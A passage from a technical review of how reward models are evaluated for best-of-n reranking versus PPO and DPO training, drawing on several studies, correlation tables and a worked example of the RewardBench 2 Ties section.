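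In this experiment, the scorers that were better for reranking also tended to be better for training, while their scores on the accuracy benchmark were only weakly related to how well they did at either. The result may differ from the Tulu experiment because the half-billion-parameter model had far more room to improve. It may also differ because all six scorers came from different model families than the policy, so none had the advantage of being closely related to it.

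### Does a scorer need to share the policy's origin?

Malik and colleagues conclude that it does, at least for PPO, but their evidence is narrow. They tested only three scorers of different origin, all with Llama 8B Instruct as the base model. That model and the Tulu models share an ancestor, Llama 3.1 8B Base, and differ only in their later fine-tuning. They did not try more distant scorers in PPO because it is complicated to use a scorer that divides text into tokens differently from the policy.

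The Llama-based scorers were the best at choosing among the starting policy's outputs, so poor judgement of those outputs can't explain their weakness in training. They may have become less accurate as the policy changed, or they may have given the outputs more similar scores. With a fixed KL penalty, small differences between scores would keep the policy near its starting point, which is consistent with the average rising only from 54.1 to 54.5 after training. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with the penalty weight cut from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap in training results remained. But this cut has the same effect on the objective as multiplying every score by about 1.5, which may not be enough to compensate.

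A third possible explanation is that scorers are biased towards familiar text. When scorers ranked responses by eight models to 977 prompts, they tended to rank the outputs of their own base model, or of its close relatives, slightly higher than other scorers did. Training against a Llama-based scorer might therefore push a Tulu policy towards features of Llama's style that are unrelated to quality. Best-of-16 would limit this effect because it can only choose among outputs that the Tulu model already writes. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

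A scorer can improve a policy from a different model family. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, two InternLM scorers more than doubled the score of a Qwen policy. The scorer's familiarity with the policy's outputs may matter more than its model family. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained LLM judges and used their comparisons of several answers as rewards. Judges trained on-policy gave better results than judges trained off-policy and judges given only grading instructions, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

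The prompts in a scorer's training data also matter. Two scorers in the Tulu experiment had the right base model but were trained only on Skywork data, while PPO used Tulu prompts. They produced policies that averaged 57.0 and 58.5, below the plateau of about 60. Unlike the Llama-based scorers, these two were also mediocre rerankers, with best-of-16 results of 50.0 and 49.2. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful scorer's recipe to their own policy and prompts instead of downloading the finished scorer.

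### How well accuracy predicts each use

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) avoided differences of origin by training ten scorers from the same base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They flipped a different share of the preference labels for each scorer. They then treated each scorer in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairs. They used the same Llama model as the policy for both best-of-n and PPO.

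For each pair, the researchers calculated how much of the possible gain the imperfect scorer delivered:

(true reward using the scorer − starting reward) / (true reward using the true reward itself − starting reward).

Suppose the policy starts at a true reward of 1. If PPO on the true reward raises this to 3 and PPO on the imperfect scorer raises it to 2, the scorer has delivered half of the gain. Ranking accuracy on the original RewardBench had a Spearman correlation with this fraction of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy predicted results for both, but better for reranking, which Wen and colleagues attribute to best-of-n being a more limited and stable form of optimisation. In both, scorers with similar accuracy could still give quite different results.

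The earlier model of random error, with normally distributed noise added to the true reward, helps to explain why accuracy isn't enough. In that model, only part of the apparent gain from choosing high scores is real. Wen and colleagues express both this real share and the ranking accuracy in terms of the amount of noise, and their two equations combine into

real share = cos²(π × accuracy).

At 75 percent accuracy, half of the apparent gain is real, and at 90 percent accuracy, about 90 percent is. In the best-of-n experiments, scorers with equal accuracy were not equally good, as they would have been if all errors were of this kind. Stronger selection caused almost no decline in the true reward when one scorer defined it, but when another did, the true reward eventually fell under nearly all the imperfect scorers. Some of the errors must therefore have been systematic, even though the researchers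 had flipped the labels at random.

A scorer's accuracy on one type of prompt predicted reranking results on that type much better than training results. For maths prompts, accuracy on maths correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results, while accuracy on other types of prompt correlated at 0.24 to 0.34. In PPO, accuracy on maths correlated at only 0.15 with maths results, less than accuracy on any other type did. Wen and colleagues suggest that different prompts influence one another during training, which can't happen in reranking.

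Best-of-n results correlated best with the scorer's accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response, while PPO results correlated best with its accuracy on pairs of an excellent and a middling one. The researchers attribute this to PPO changing the policy more, so that its outputs became good enough for the second kind of comparison to matter. This fits the earlier finding that errors among the best outputs do more harm as the KL divergence grows. The difference may not hold for best-of-n with a very large n, which also depends on how accurately the scorer ranks the best outputs.

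Measuring accuracy on the policy's own outputs made little difference. For PPO, the correlation was 0.65 with the policy's outputs and 0.61 with RewardBench's mixture of responses from many models, a difference within the margin of error. For best-of-n, it was 0.64 with the policy's outputs and 0.75 with RewardBench's. But these scorers all shared the policy's base model, so the experiment couldn't show whether an on-policy test would identify a scorer that is a poor match for the policy.

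### Human votes after DPO

The true reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment was a reward model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes instead. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine public scorers. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena then compared the models without knowing which was which, and the researchers used the 12,190 votes to rate each model.

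The best scorer, Athene-RM-70B, produced a model with a rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained Llama. On the Arena's scale, that lead corresponds to winning about 55 percent of votes. Four of the nine trained models rated slightly below the untrained one, though within the margin of error. Larger scorers were not reliably better teachers. The 340-billion-parameter scorer produced the lowest-rated model, and InternLM2-7B was a better teacher than InternLM2-20B, as it was in the later experiment by Ma and colleagues.

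Frick and colleagues then checked which offline measurements best predicted these ratings. The best predictor was how accurately a scorer picked the response people had preferred from a pair, with a correlation of about 0.77. They also had each scorer rank 20 language models by the average quality of their responses, but how closely this ranking matched the human one had almost no correlation with the results of training. A scorer can rank models well by favouring the typical style of the stronger ones and still misjudge many individual pairs like those it has to label for training.

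When the researchers measured accuracy on several types of prompt, such as hard, mathematical and programming prompts, a scorer's low results predicted the quality of the model trained with it slightly better than its mean did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. But some weaknesses did little harm. In a separate test that used unit tests to judge programs, InternLM2-7B preferred the correct program only 44 percent of the time, yet training with it produced the third-best model.

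Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the human ratings. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because Frick and colleagues had chosen their scorers partly for doing well on it. The scores therefore fell in a narrow range, where small accidental differences can determine the sign of a correlation.

These findings may not carry over to PPO. Frick and colleagues trained with DPO, and they caution that PPO may require different things of a scorer. Each scorer rated 16 stored responses to every prompt. The top-rated response became the preferred one in a training pair, and the other came from a randomly chosen rank that was the same for all scorers. The pairs therefore depended only on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them. The scorers also didn't rate new outputs as the policy changed, so the policy couldn't learn to exploit scoring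 errors over many rounds. In both respects, this training is closer to best-of-16 than to PPO.

### The top choice or the whole order?

Venkatkrishna and colleagues predict a code verifier's value in best-of-n from its top-choice accuracy (how often it picks the best program in a list) and its value in training from how well it orders the whole list. They measure that ordering with Kendall's tau, roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. They did not train any policy with these verifiers, so their "RL" results show only how well the verifiers rank programs.

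The researchers trained verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In the full recipe, a verifier reasons at length, learns from its own fresh attempts and learns from wrong verdicts as well as right ones. The researchers removed one ingredient at a time to measure its contribution. Long reasoning improved both top-choice accuracy and tau much more in large verifiers than in small ones. Learning from wrong verdicts raised top-choice accuracy by about 12.6 percentage points at every size. It raised tau, multiplied by 100, by 7.2 points in the smallest verifiers and 10.8 in the largest.

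Venkatkrishna and colleagues also report that learning from fresh attempts helps ranking more than selection. In the largest verifiers, it added 9.0 points of tau and 5.5 points of top-choice accuracy on programs similar to the training data. These gains aren't directly comparable, because tau multiplied by 100 runs from −100 to 100, while accuracy runs from 0 to 100. Without ties, a tau gain of 9.0 equals only 4.5 percentage points of ranking accuracy.

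The measures also treat unreadable verdicts differently. One of the smallest verifiers gave a readable verdict only 43 percent of the time. The top-choice measure counted its unreadable verdicts as wrong, and the verifier scored below chance. Tau left those verdicts out, and on the hardest programs this verifier got the highest tau of any verifier its size.

A test with real best-of-16 selection casts doubt on using top-choice accuracy only to judge scorers for reranking and tau only to judge them for training. Twenty-one verifiers chose among programs that another model had written for 1,055 problems. Tau predicted the order of the verifiers better than top-choice accuracy among the smallest verifiers (a correlation of 0.81 versus 0.52) and the largest (0.98 versus 0.88), while top-choice accuracy did better among the middle-sized ones (0.90 versus 0.62). Many of the verifiers performed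 too similarly to rank reliably, but in the 37 comparisons with a statistically clear winner, tau predicted the winner in all 37 and top-choice accuracy in 35.

Wen and colleagues provide the missing comparison with actual PPO runs. They collected five responses per prompt and used them to score each scorer on several measures of quality. The table shows how each measure correlates (Spearman) with the results of best-of-n and PPO.

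| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ranking accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Result of best-of-5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Pearson correlation of scores | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

All the ranking measures predicted a scorer's performance in both reranking and training about equally well, and the differences between the measures were within the margin of error. Top-choice accuracy, which measures how often a scorer picks the best of five responses, predicted PPO results almost as well as tau, which measures how well it ranks all five. These results give little support for selecting rerankers by top-choice accuracy and rewards by tau. Calibration error did not predict performance in either use.

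Pearson correlation depends on the gaps between scores, while Kendall's tau depends only on their order, yet the two predicted PPO results equally well. This is only weak evidence that spacing doesn't matter, because all ten scorers had the same base model and the same training loss, which included a penalty on large scores, so their spacing may have been similar. By contrast, Razin and colleagues deliberately included a scorer that ranked outputs perfectly but with very small gaps between scores, and the model trained with it improved slowly.

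### A test with several correct answers

The Ties section of RewardBench 2 is unusual because it tests the gaps between scores as well as their order. Its 102 prompts each have many acceptable answers. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven. A scorer earns credit for placing every correct answer above every wrong one, and further credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

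Suppose a policy answers "red", "green" and "brown" equally often, and only "brown" is wrong. A scorer that gives these answers 5, 4 and 3.5 ranks them correctly, so best-of-n returns a correct answer whenever it has one to choose from. But the gap between green and brown is only 0.5, compared with 1 between red and green. In training, the average score is 4.17, so green has an advantage of −0.17 and becomes less common even though it is correct. If a second scorer gives 5, 4.8 and 1, the average is 3.6 and green has an advantage of 1.2. The second scorer would pass both parts of the test.

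Malik and colleagues designed Ties with this in mind, so that the signal in favour of correctness would be stronger than the signal against variety among correct answers. They haven't shown that it predicts training results. The best scorer built on Llama 8B Instruct scored 76.4 on Ties and the best one built on Tulu 8B SFT scored 60.6, yet the Llama-based scorers were worse teachers for the Tulu policy. Ties also correlated less with best-of-16 results than most of the benchmark's other sections did, though the researchers point out that none of the best-of-16 tasks directly tests what Ties measures.

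### Choosing a test for each use

The best-supported test of a scorer for reranking is best-of-n itself. Developers can sample a set of outputs from the policy they plan to use, label them once, and compare the outputs that each candidate scorer ranks highest. The prompts should resemble those the system will receive, because accuracy on one type of prompt is a weaker predictor of reranking performance on another. A general benchmark is good enough for a shortlist, given the correlation of 0.87 across 113 scorers.

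For training, the evidence supports using accuracy benchmarks mainly to reject bad scorers. More specific tests are promising, but each rests on a handful of scorers:

- Wen and colleagues' results favour several responses per prompt, and pairs that set excellent responses against middling ones.
- Frick and colleagues' results favour checking a scorer's weakest category, though only after DPO.
- Razin and colleagues' results favour combining accuracy with reward variance on the policy's own outputs.

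The three studies in this section that used PPO tested only 33 scorers in total. Their policies also differed in how much they could still improve, and decent scorers all look alike when the policy is near its limit. Developers therefore have good reason to try their shortlisted scorers in short training runs before a long one, using the intended policy and prompts and checking the results against trusted labels. They should first put the scores on a common scale, and they can add a run with random rewards as a baseline. Short runs can't reveal scorer errors that the policy learns to exploit only later, so the checks against trusted labels have to continue during the full run.
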